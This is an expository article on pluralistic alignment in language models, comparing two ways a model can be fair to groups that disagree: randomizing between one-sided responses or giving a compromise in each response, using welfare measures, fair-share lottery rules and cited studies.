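# Fairness to groups in language models: randomizing between responses or compromising within each one

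## Two ways for one model to be fair to several groups

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to a request, or prompt. One model usually serves many people who want different things from it. A response to a disputed political or moral question can please one group of users and annoy another, and so can smaller choices, such as how blunt to make a piece of advice. Researchers call the attempt to build models for people with conflicting preferences *pluralistic alignment*.

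Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of this research, use the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Some residents want the expansion and others want to keep driving. A model that receives this question thousands of times can be fair to both camps in two ways. It can argue for the expansion in some responses and against it in others, in fair proportions. Or it can give everyone the same even-handed response that both camps can accept. Randomizing is easy for a language model because chance already plays a part in nearly everything it writes.

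### Sampling, policies and lotteries

A model builds its response from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*. The model then repeats the computation with the new token added to the text. A high temperature setting raises the chance of drawing unlikely tokens, and at zero the software always takes the most likely one. One early difference can change the rest of the text, so the same prompt can yield quite different responses.

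Even at temperature zero, a model's responses can vary. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by Horace He, 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero produced 80 distinct texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave "New York City". The texts differed because the number of other requests the server was processing at the same time affected the order of some additions, and therefore the rounding. After Horace He made the computation independent of that number, all 1,000 texts were identical. This variation is noise, and to be fair by varying its responses, a model would have to vary them in the right proportions on questions where people disagree.

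Models' answers to such questions vary a little between runs. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) asked eight models 42 forced-choice questions about human nature, morality, truth and similar topics, ten times each. Two runs of the same model gave different answers 13% of the time on average, with Claude Opus 5 at 5% and DeepSeek V4 Flash at 21%. So these models already mix their answers slightly, in proportions that presumably nobody chose.

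A model's *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, is the set of probabilities with which it gives its various responses to a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses π(y|x) for the probability of response y given prompt x. Economists call a probability distribution over outcomes a *lottery*, and Brodkey and Tamez (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use that word for a distribution over responses. For any one prompt, then, the policy is a lottery from which the system draws one response each time someone sends the prompt. Always giving the same response is also a lottery, in which that response has probability 1.

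### Two groups and three responses

Suppose the city's residents form two groups. Group 1, a share p of the population, wants more car-free streets. Group 2, the remaining 1 − p, wants to keep the streets open to cars. The model can give one of three responses. Response A recommends the expansion and argues for it. Response B recommends leaving the streets as they are and argues against the expansion. Response C lays out what shopkeepers, drivers, cyclists and people with limited mobility stand to gain or lose, without recommending either option.

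A group's *utility* is a number for how well a response serves it. Let each group get 1 from the response on its own side and 0 from the response on the other side, and let C give both groups the same utility t, somewhere between 0 and 1. Writing group 1's utility first:

- A gives (1, 0)
- B gives (0, 1)
- C gives (t, t)

Much depends on t, which might be 0.9 for a compromise written so well that both camps feel understood, and 0.2 for a string of evasions.

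When the model draws its response from a lottery, a group's utility is its average over the draws. If A, B and C have probabilities a, b and c, group 1's expected utility is a + tc and group 2's is b + tc. For example, if t = 0.6 and the probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, group 1's expected utility is 0.68 and group 2's is 0.38.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, use almost the same example, with two groups of equal size and a compromise, C, worth 1/2 to each. Developers commonly train models on comparisons, in which people mark the better of two responses. If developers pool the comparisons from both groups, every pair of responses is tied: half the people prefer A to C, the other half prefer C to A, and the other pairs split the same way. The pooled data don't identify C as the compromise, and chance variation in the sample may lead the model to choose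 A or B, which leaves one group with nothing. Zhong and colleagues therefore record which group each comparison came from, which lets them find the compromise. However, their procedure for Nash welfare (one of the measures below) searches only among policies that always give the same response, so it doesn't consider a mixture of A and B.

### Three measures of welfare

Ranking policies requires a rule that combines the groups' utilities into a single number. *Utilitarian welfare* is the sum of the utilities, weighted by group size. *Egalitarian welfare* is the utility of the worst-off group. *Nash welfare*, which goes back to John Nash's work on bargaining, is the product of the utilities, each raised to the power of the group's share. For two groups with utilities u₁ and u₂ and shares p and 1 − p, it is u₁^p × u₂^(1−p). Ranking policies by the weighted sum of logarithms, p log u₁ + (1 −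 p) log u₂, gives the same order.

Here is how the measures score three policies when p is 0.7 and t is 0.5.

| Policy | Utilities of groups 1 and 2 | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 and 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| A 80% of the time, B 20% | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Always C | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each measure ranks a different one of these policies highest. Utilitarian welfare is highest when the model sides with the majority every time. Egalitarian welfare is highest under the compromise, even if group 2 is only one resident in a thousand, because it doesn't depend on group size. Nash welfare is highest under the 80–20 mixture. It rises with the majority's utility but is zero if any group gets nothing. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, place all three on one scale of aversion to inequality, with utilitarian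 welfare at zero, egalitarian welfare at infinity and Nash welfare in between.

Nash welfare also depends on where the zero of utility lies. Adding 1 to every utility in the table gives "always A" the highest score, 1.62, against 1.59 for the mixture and 1.50 for the compromise, though nobody's preferences have changed. Zhong and colleagues add a constant of this kind to keep all the values positive, and they note that its size can change which policy is best. The zero therefore needs a meaning, and in the car-free streets example it stands for a response worth nothing to the group.

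### Before the draw and after it

We can judge a lottery *ex ante*, by the expected utilities before the draw, or *ex post*, by the response drawn.

Suppose the two groups are equal in size, t is 1/2, and the model tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B. Each group expects 1/2, which is what C would give it, so the coin toss and the compromise are equally good for everyone ex ante. They are very different ex post, because each toss gives one group all it wanted and the other nothing.

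Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, study where to build a public facility, a problem with the same structure. Suppose two people live two units apart. If the facility is built at one of their homes, picked at random, each person has an expected distance of 1, so the largest expected distance (the ex ante measure) is 1. But one of them always has to travel 2, so the expected largest distance (the ex post measure) is 2. If the facility is built midway between the homes, both measures are 1.

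For welfare formulas, the difference depends on the order of two operations. One can average a person's utility over the draws and then apply the formula, or, as Park and colleagues do, apply the formula to each draw and then average the results. With the square root as the formula, which is halfway between utilitarian and Nash welfare on their scale, the coin toss gives each group √0.5, or about 0.71, if the averaging comes first, and 0.5 if it comes last. The compromise gives 0.71 in either order.

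Some requirements are ex ante by nature. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026) gives the example of a developer with two versions of a chatbot. The strict version responds harmfully to 0.2% of risky prompts and refuses 12% of the people who ask for something harmless. The lenient version's rates are 1% and 2%. A safety team will accept at most 0.5% harmful replies, and a hospital will accept at most 9% refusals, so neither version satisfies both. If the developer sends a random two thirds of conversations to the strict version and the rest to the lenient one, the rates come to about 0.47% and 8.7%, which meets both limits. Individual conversations are no more balanced as a result, but the limits apply to averages.

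### Diversity inside a response and across responses

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which defines three kinds of pluralism.

A model has *Overton pluralism* if it outputs all the reasonable answers to a query. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model has *steerable pluralism* if it can answer faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as that of a culture or a school of thought. It has *distributional pluralism* with respect to a population if it is as likely to give any response as that population is.

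Wu and Bodhwani apply all three kinds of pluralism to the car-free streets. They imagine three positions: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, and keep current access. A model with Overton pluralism covers all three positions. A steerable model told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility answers coherently from that priority. If 50%, 30% and 20% of the residents hold the three positions, a model with distributional pluralism gives them in the same proportions across its responses.

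Steering would remove much of the conflict if the model always had the relevant facts about the person asking. Chatbots with user accounts sometimes have them, through custom instructions and stored memories, and Brodkey and Tamez point out that a policy can then give different users different lotteries. The conflict remains wherever the model lacks such information or one policy has to serve everybody.

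Overton pluralism presents a range of perspectives within each response. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train a model with a reward for covering many genuine human perspectives and keeping each one distinct. Someone who asked an ideal model of this kind the same question a hundred times might get a hundred near-identical surveys of the debate. Under distributional pluralism, each response can be one-sided, and the balance appears only across many responses. A model that can only answer yes or no cannot present several perspectives at once. Sorensen and colleagues note that Overton pluralism needs responses long enough to hold several answers, and that short answers may call for another kind of pluralism.

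These two concepts do not exactly match compromising and mixing. Response C surveys the considerations, so it comes close to Overton pluralism. "Expand with exemptions" would also be a compromise, but it takes a middle position and leaves the others out. Wu and Bodhwani warn that finding one broadly acceptable response is not the same as representing the range of people's preferences and how common each one is. A mixture need not copy the population's frequencies, and people disagree about which frequencies it should follow.

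### Mix, compromise, or let something else decide

When a single policy must serve groups that disagree, should it vary its responses from one occasion to the next or make every response a compromise?

One camp favours randomizing between responses. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, a study of voting rather than of language models, presume that choosing any single outcome is "prima facie unfair". A fair decision gives everyone some share, whether by lottery or by taking turns. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, apply this idea to language models, which already respond at random. Any one answer to a controversial question will omit something that matters to one side, so fairness may count against always giving it. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which is named for the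 Nash equilibrium rather than Nash welfare, adds an example with three types of people, almost equal in number, who have different favourites. The policy that maximizes a single reward always gives one favourite, and a tiny change in group sizes can switch it to another, while a near-uniform mixture barely changes.

Others would build the compromise into each response, because a person who asks a question usually sees only one. Conitzer and colleagues also describe this option. A voting rule could pick a few answers that together represent the voters, and the model could list them as bullet points. Park and colleagues model a setting where users have different tastes that the system has to guess. In that setting, a designer averse to inequality may hedge within a single output by making some choices to suit each group.

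The third position is that neither policy is right in general. Under a welfare rule, mixing might be better for some values of p and t and the compromise for others, or the choice might depend on the kind of question. Aziz and colleagues have in mind frequent decisions with low stakes, such as when a club holds its weekly meetings. For rare decisions with high stakes, they regard a single outcome as best and a lottery as second best. It is unclear which kind of decision a chatbot's response is, since thousands of people may ask the same question in a week but each of them may ask it only once.

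## The case for mixing responses across queries

The argument for mixing starts from the fact that a model answers the same question many times. A city can have only one street plan at a time, but a chatbot that is asked thousands of times about expanding car-free streets can divide its responses between supporters and opponents. Aziz and colleagues give the similar examples of a public broadcaster that divides its airtime between languages and a server that repeatedly chooses whose job to run next. If 30% of viewers speak the smaller language, a broadcaster that fills every hour with the larger one gives them nothing, though it could easily give them some airtime. A model that always argues for the expansion treats its opponents the same way.

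### Fair shares

To work out what each person is due, Aziz and colleagues assume that each person either likes or dislikes each outcome. A person's utility is then the total probability of the outcomes they like. Each of the n people owns an equal share of the probability, 1/n, and four requirements build on this idea.

*Individual fair share* guarantees each of n users a utility of at least 1/n, so with ten users, each must get a response they like at least 10% of the time. *Unanimous fair share* lets people with identical preferences add up their shares, so three like-minded users out of ten must get a response they like at least 30% of the time. Suppose 70% of residents like only response A, which supports the expansion, and 30% like only response B, which opposes it. A must then come up at least 70% of the time and B at least 30%, so only one lottery is acceptable.

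Preferences often overlap without being identical. *Average fair share* requires that if all members of a group like some response in common, their average utility is at least the group's share of the population. *Core fair share* applies to every coalition, whatever its members like. Suppose a coalition with 75% of the people controlled 75% of the probability, divided it among responses however it chose, and got no utility from the remaining 25%. If that would leave at least one member better off than the proposed lottery does, and no member worse off, the coalition has a valid objection. A lottery is in the core if no coalition has a valid objection.

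An example with four users, adapted from Aziz and colleagues, shows how the requirements differ. User 1 likes only response X, user 2 likes X and Y, user 3 likes only Y, and user 4 likes only Z.

| Probabilities of X, Y and Z | Utilities of users 1 to 4 | Individual fair share | Average fair share | Core fair share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25, 0.50 | Yes | No | No |
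| 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.35, 0.70, 0.35, 0.30 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.375, 0.375, 0.25 | 0.375, 0.75, 0.375, 0.25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three lotteries give each user a utility of at least 0.25. But under the first, users 1 and 2, who make up half the population and both like X, average only 0.375. The second lottery fixes that, but users 1, 2 and 3 can still object. If they split their 75% of the probability evenly between X and Y, they would get 0.375, 0.75 and 0.375, which is more for each of them. The third lottery gives them those utilities and leaves user 4 with 0.25. It is also the lottery that maximizes Nash welfare, and Aziz and colleagues prove that doing so always satisfies all four requirements.

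### Random dictatorship

The simplest way to give people their shares is *random dictatorship*, which means drawing a person at random and giving that person's favourite response. Despite the name, everyone has the same small chance of deciding the response. In the car-free streets example, the model gives A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p.

A random draw can work badly when people like several responses equally. Suppose both groups also like response C, the even-handed survey of the considerations. If the draw picks a supporter of the expansion who names A, the opponents get nothing, even though the supporter would have been just as happy with C. The *conditional utilitarian rule* avoids this by assigning each person's share to whichever of their liked responses the most people like. Here that is C for everybody, so the model always gives C. The rule therefore allows a compromise,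 and it divides the responses only when no single response pleases everyone. But this approach assumes that people either like a response or don't, so it cannot represent a compromise that each group finds 60% as good as its favourite.

Both rules are *strategyproof*, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Under random dictatorship, a person's report matters only if they are drawn, and it doesn't affect their chance of being drawn. If they are drawn, they do best by naming a true favourite. Other fair rules can reward lying. Suppose one user likes X and Y, another likes only Y, and a third likes only Z. A rule that maximizes the worst-off user's utility gives Y and Z half the time each. If the first user pretends to like only X, the same rule gives each response a third of the time, and that user's true utility rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

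Random dictatorship and the conditional utilitarian rule can waste probability. Suppose one of five users likes responses a and b, another a and c, another b and d, another c and d, and the last only d. The conditional utilitarian rule gives a 20% of the time, b 10%, c 10% and d 60%. Splitting the combined 20% for b and c equally between a and d leaves the first four users exactly as well off and raises the fifth user's chance of getting a response they like from 60% to 70%. A lottery is *efficient* if no change would make some users better off without making others worse off, so the rule's lottery is inefficient here.

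Aziz and colleagues recount a 2005 proof by Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong that no rule can be efficient and strategyproof and also guarantee individual fair share. Always giving the most popular response is efficient and strategyproof, but it ignores minorities. Maximizing Nash or egalitarian welfare is efficient and gives everyone a fair share, but people can manipulate it. The conditional utilitarian rule is strategyproof and gives everyone a fair share, but it isn't efficient. In simulations with up to 20 voters and 20 outcomes, maximizing Nash welfare achieved, on average, 88% to 98% of the highest possible utilitarian welfare, and the conditional utilitarian rule did slightly better. The loss can be much larger in contrived cases with many voters.

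The conditional utilitarian rule also suits a polarized public, in which each camp likes only its own side's responses. How often a camp's responses come up then depends on the camps' relative sizes, but only the camp's own tastes affect which of its responses are used. Supporters of car-free streets would settle among themselves which arguments to put in their 70% of responses, and opponents would do the same with their 30%. The egalitarian rule lacks this property. It also treats a thousand like-minded people the same as one, so most of them have no reason to take part.

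### One set of parameters in place of a lottery

These rules assume that people vote on a short list of outcomes. A language model has endless possible responses, and its behaviour depends on numerical parameters that nobody can vote on directly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) adapts random dictatorship to this setting.

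They describe each response by a list of features, which might include how long or how blunt it is. Each person places a numerical value on each feature, and their utility is linear in the features, meaning that it is the sum of each feature multiplied by its value. Every query is a choice between two responses, and the vector α is the first response's features minus the second's. Person n's preference for the first response over the second is α·θₙ, where θₙ is the list of that person's values. The model has its own list of values, θ, and picks the first response with probability σ(α·θ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

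The welfare of person n is the utility they get from the model beyond what a coin toss between the two responses would give them, averaged over queries:

Uₙ(θ) = E[(α·θₙ)(σ(α·θ) − ½)]

Only the model's choice probability depends on θ, so it is possible to take θₙ out of the average. What remains is the model's *impact vector*:

ψ(θ) = E[α(σ(α·θ) − ½)]

It follows that Uₙ = θₙ·ψ(θ). Wojtowicz and colleagues compare the impact vector to quantities of goods. The vector lists how much more of each feature people get than they would from coin tosses, and θₙ gives each feature's value to person n.

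Suppose the only issue is whether advice should be blunt or gentle, so that α is 1. If 70% of people prefer blunt advice, random dictatorship gives it 70% of the time. The impact is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. A model with a single parameter θ can produce the same mix, since σ(θ) equals 0.7 when θ is about 0.85. The developer doesn't need a separate model for each person, or a lottery to choose among them, because sampling from the one model already mixes the responses.

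Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this works generally. The possible impacts form a convex set, so any weighted average of possible impacts is also possible. The impact of random dictatorship is such an average of the impacts that would be best for each person. If it lies in the interior of the set, a single list of parameters reproduces it exactly and gives each person the same welfare as random dictatorship. If it lies on the edge, a single list can come as close as the developer likes. However, the match is in average impact over all queries. With many queries and few features, a model can match that average without dividing its responses 70–30 on any particular question.

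Random dictatorship remains strategyproof here. Drawing a new person for each query has the same expected impact as drawing one person to decide everything, so each person in effect controls a fixed share of the probability on every query. They do best by using that share to support the response they prefer, and exaggerating how much they care has no effect. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that any rule is strategyproof if it settles each query by a vote in which extra support never hurts a response. A plain majority vote on every query meets that condition, so strategyproofness is not a reason to prefer mixing to majority rule. Unlike majority rule, however, random dictatorship gives the minority a share of the probability.

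Standard training may already work somewhat like this lottery. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually pool comparisons from many labelers and fit one scoring function to them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if the queries in training and in use have the same distribution, the fitted scores have the same impact as picking a random labeler for each query and following that labeler's choice. This is random dictatorship when labelers always choose the response they prefer and each labeler has the same weight on every query. When labelers' choices are noisy, and noisier the less they care, the method is no longer strategyproof. Labelers can gain influence over the model by acting as if their preferences were stronger than they are, and exaggerating further always helps.

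This equivalence holds for a model that uses the fitted scores directly as choice probabilities. In practice, developers then train the model to produce high-scoring responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that even a small gap in scores can then shift a large amount of probability. The finished model may therefore give the majority's response far more than 70% of the time, a problem called preference collapse. Any lottery that pooled training produces is also only as representative as the labeling pool.

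### When a minority cares intensely

Under random dictatorship, the chance of each response depends on how many people prefer it, not on how strongly they prefer it. Suppose blunt advice is worth 1 more than gentle advice to the 90% of people who slightly prefer it, and 20 less to the other 10%, who find it very upsetting. Random dictatorship gives blunt advice 90% of the time. Compared with a coin toss between the two, each person in the majority gains 0.4 and each person in the minority loses 8, for an average loss of 0.44. Always giving gentle advice would produce an average gain of 0.55 over the coin toss.

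Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, for any fixed chances of drawing each person, there are preferences for which random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible utilitarian welfare. The proof excludes the case in which the welfare measure counts only one person. They also note that random dictatorship does badly when the best policy is a compromise unlike anyone's favourite.

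They first reply that they did not find preferences this lopsided in real data. They applied the framework to four datasets in which people chose between pairs of options. The one about language models, Community Alignment, has more than 200,000 comparisons of model responses by people in five countries, and the analysis covers the 2,387 annotators who made at least 20 comparisons each. The smallest, 412 Food Rescue, has 19 people who made 45 comparisons each. In the table, the majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question, so 0.60 means an 80–20 split.

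| Dataset | What people chose between | Majority margin | Welfare lost under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney Allocation | Two patients who need a kidney | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | Two language model responses | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | Two recipients of donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | Two groups of characters in a trolley problem | 0.41 | 41.8% |

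The losses are relative to the policy with the highest utilitarian welfare, and they grow as people become more evenly divided. Much of the loss arises because random dictatorship is meant to give the smaller side some of the responses. If everyone cares equally and a question splits people 80–20, always siding with the majority produces an average gain of 0.3 over a coin toss, while random dictatorship produces 0.18, a loss of 40%. Utilitarian welfare counts every response given to the smaller side as a loss, but someone who thinks the minority has a claim to 20% of the responses would not consider all of that loss a waste.

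When choices were nearly deterministic, welfare also varied less from person to person under random dictatorship than under either the utilitarian policy or pooled RLHF. In Community Alignment, though, all three policies left some people worse off than a coin toss would have.

The evidence that intense minorities are rare is weaker than it looks in the table. Wojtowicz and colleagues inferred people's values from their choices, so a person counts as caring more if their choices are more consistent. Nobody asked the annotators how much was at stake for them. The fitted values also predict some choices poorly. On comparisons held out from the fitting, they correctly predicted 88% of choices about kidneys and 75% in Community Alignment, but only 60% in Moral Machine, where the loss was largest.

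The other reply is to impose *harm floors*, where a developer maximizes utilitarian welfare on the condition that nobody's welfare falls below a set level. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this is the same as ordinary utilitarian maximization with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. The floor could be zero, so that nobody does worse than with coin tosses, or it could be whatever each person would get under random dictatorship.

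In the example of blunt and gentle advice, a floor of zero forces a coin toss, because any other proportions would put one side below the floor. The average gain drops from 0.55 to 0. A floor of −0.2 allows gentle advice 70% of the time, for an average gain of 0.22. Without floors, the best policy is to give gentle advice every time, so the floors are the only reason to mix here. In Community Alignment, the floors held for every annotator, but average welfare again fell as the floors rose. Most of the drop came from a small number of people whose floors were hard to meet, and including them made everyone else worse off.

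Harm floors lose part of random dictatorship's appeal because they depend on how strongly people care, which again gives people a reason to exaggerate. This framework also limits the model to choosing between two given responses. The framework can show whether mixing is better than siding with the majority, but it leaves out a third response written to suit both sides.

### Lotteries that give a bare majority everything

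Some proposals for training language models use lotteries for a different purpose. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses them to respect majorities even when their preferences go in circles. Suppose a third of people rank red over blue over green, a third rank green over red over blue, and a third rank blue over green over red. Two thirds then prefer red to blue, two thirds prefer blue to green, and two thirds prefer green to red. Whichever colour the model gives, two thirds of people would prefer the same other colour.

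A *maximal lottery* gets around this. To compare two lotteries, draw one response from each and ask a random person which they prefer. A lottery is maximal if, against every other lottery, it wins at least as often as it loses. In the three-colour example, the maximal lottery gives each colour a third of the time. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model in a game against an opponent, where each side tries to produce the response people prefer. It seeks the game's Nash equilibrium rather than high Nash welfare. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning approximates maximal lotteries.

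When there is no cycle, the maximal lottery doesn't mix responses. Suppose two people in five rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. The maximal lottery gives blue every time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this as a strength, because standard reward training would favour red, which wins more pairwise comparisons in total. But under unanimous fair share, the two people who prefer red would be entitled to 40% of the responses, and the maximal lottery gives them none. In the car-free streets example, a 51% majority for the expansion means the model always gives response A.

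Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, show that, barring ties, Nash learning mixes responses if and only if no response beats every other by majority. When it mixes, it uses at least three responses. A cycle among some of the responses does not guarantee mixing. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote, so the model always gives the fourth.

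Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of a single response winning in this way falls towards zero as the number of possible responses grows. They take this as a sign that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences. But their proof assumes that each labeler draws a ranking independently from the same random process, whereas many people in a political camp have the same favourite. If more than half the population shares a favourite, it always wins, however many other responses there are. With only three responses, winners are common even without camps. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produced a cycle.

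### Guarantees for overlapping groups

Nash learning has a strong welfare guarantee. Comparisons show which response people prefer but not by how much, so a model trained on them can miss the policy with the highest utilitarian welfare. *Distortion* is the welfare of that best policy divided by the welfare of the learned policy, in the worst case, so 1 is perfect. Halpern and colleagues report that when each person supplies one comparison, no method has a better worst-case distortion than Nash learning. But the guarantee covers average welfare across the whole population, so a minority can still do badly.

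Brodkey, Tamez and Roth extend the guarantee to groups. The developer lists the groups in advance, and they may overlap, as older users and women do. As comparisons accumulate, the distortion for every group on the list falls to at most

(β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1),

where β measures how reliably people choose the response they prefer. At β = 2 this is about 1.31, so each group gets at least 76% of the welfare that the best single lottery for that group would give it. The bound is the same for large and small groups, although small ones need more data. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, and the developer's limits on the policy allow the model to always give it to them, the group's distortion can approach 1.

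Groups with opposite preferences can all have this guarantee because the lottery depends on which groups the user belongs to. A single lottery for everyone couldn't provide it. If two equal groups have different favourites and each gets nothing from the other's, the fairest single lottery gives each group half of what it could have had, a distortion of 2.

Mixing is still useful because a user can belong to several groups with different tastes. Ten groups can form up to 1,024 combinations, so a separate lottery for each combination would divide the data too finely. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth instead keep one lottery per group and give each user a weighted mixture of the lotteries for their groups. Training adjusts the weights so that no group could do much better with another single lottery.

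They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using six overlapping groups defined by such things as age and coffee expertise. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning. A lottery that simply gave each coffee a quarter of the time, with no training at all, scored 1.12. It served the worst-off group better than Nash learning did, because Nash learning improved the population's average at the expense of several groups. (All the lotteries had to stay fairly close to equal proportions, so the test did not include policies that always give the same coffee.)

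The equal lottery did far worse in a second test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" The lottery scored 1.74, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.07 for the new method (lower is better), partly because a third of its responses were factually wrong.

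## The case for a compromise in every response

A fair lottery gives each group its share of the responses, but a person who asks a question once gets only one response. Suppose an opponent of car-free streets asks about the expansion and the draw produces response A, the argument for it. Another user receives response B, so the model is treating the two camps in proportion. That doesn't help the opponent, who has read only one side of the dispute and doesn't know that the same question could have produced the opposite advice. The comparison with a public broadcaster fails here because a viewer who speaks the smaller language can tune in at another hour, while hardly anyone asks a chatbot the same question ten times to see both sides.

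A one-sided response can also change what the reader thinks. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which conversations with language models shifted people's political attitudes, even when nobody intended to persuade them. Under a lottery, chance would decide which way each user shifted. Stray and colleagues argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of both sides. They would rather have one source that everyone trusts than a separate one for each hostile camp.

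### Approval of balanced and one-sided responses

Stray and colleagues call a response neutral if it has *maximum equal approval*. They first rule out any response if another would get more approval from one side and no less from the other. Of those that remain, the neutral response is the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

They tested the idea with 7,434 people in the United States and 20 disputed issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. The 200 prompts came from Reddit posts and ranged from neutral to strongly slanted. Five models answered each prompt in their default manner. GPT-5.4 also wrote a response from each side and a balanced one, which had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. Each participant stated a position on four issues and rated one randomly chosen response on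 each, without knowing which model wrote it. Approval scores run from 0 to 1.

| Response | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written from the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Coin toss between those two (calculated) | 0.605 | 0.615 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

If each group values its own side's response at 1 and the other side's at 0, the balanced response is worth about 0.78 to each. This average over 20 issues is a rough estimate of t, the value of the compromise in the car-free streets example. A coin toss between the two sides' responses is worth 0.5, so both groups do better with the compromise. But a large majority might do better with a mixture that gives it more than 78% of the responses.

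The compromise also left fewer readers very unhappy. Participants saw the one-sided responses regardless of their own views, much as they would under a lottery. Across seven questions, 14% of the ratings of one-sided responses averaged 0.25 or less, compared with 4% for balanced responses. The share averaging 0.75 or more was 34% for one-sided responses and 42% for balanced ones.

Approval is a rough measure of utility, since people may like a response that teaches them little. It is also a poor test of fairness. Participants rated a response from their own side about as fair as the balanced one, with an average difference of at most 2%. If a user is randomly given a response from their own side, they will probably not notice that it leaves anything out.

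### A survey, common ground or a middle position

People use the word "compromise" for at least three kinds of response, which serve different groups.

A *survey of views* sets out the competing positions and the reasons for each. Response C and the balanced response that Stray and colleagues tested are both surveys. A survey suits people who haven't made up their minds, and it can include a small camp as easily as a large one. It fails people whose view it leaves out, people who wanted a recommendation, and people who think the other side doesn't deserve a hearing.

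A *statement of common ground* contains only what everyone can accept. On car-free streets, both camps might agree that ambulances need access and that shops need deliveries. Such a statement suits a group that has to act together, but it can leave out someone's main demand if others dispute it. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write these statements. In one example, three people discussed whether to lower speed limits. Two thought the limits were mostly fine, and the third wanted lower ones to cut pollution, fuel use and deaths. The model wrote that the current limits are appropriate, but that the authorities should enforce them more strictly near schools and teach drivers how speeding affects fuel use and pollution. Its statement included the third person's reasons but omitted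 the demand for lower limits.

A *middle position* takes a stance between the extremes, such as expanding the car-free streets with exemptions. It suits people who hold it and people who would accept it to avoid losing outright, but it can be less popular than it looks. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about gun control that divided participants into six viewpoints. About 61% wanted stricter laws to reduce violence. Only about 5% held the mixed position, which accepted regulation but affirmed gun rights, so a model that always gave the mixed answer would be promoting the view of a small minority.

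A response can seem neutral without representing many people. Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured how politically slanted people judged seven models to be and how many viewpoints the models' responses covered. The models that seemed more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.41. With only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance, but the pattern is plausible because a generic centrist answer offends few people and leaves out most positions.

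### Ranking drafts by predicted agreement

The simplest way to get a compromise is to ask for one in the prompt, as Stray and colleagues did. Bakker and colleagues, at DeepMind, built a more elaborate system in 2022. They recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom and sorted them into 746 small groups. Each member wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to tax unhealthy food. A language model with 70 billion parameters generated 16 draft statements from these opinions. A second model, the reward model, used each person's opinion to predict how far they would agree with each draft. The system then combined the predictions using a welfare formula and showed the group the draft with the highest score.

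The formula covers a whole family of measures:

W(u₁, …, uₙ) = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α))/n]^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is person i's predicted agreement and α is the aversion to inequality, on the same scale that Park and colleagues use. Setting α = 0 gives utilitarian welfare (here the average), α = 1 gives Nash welfare (here the geometric mean), and the limit as α approaches infinity is egalitarian welfare.

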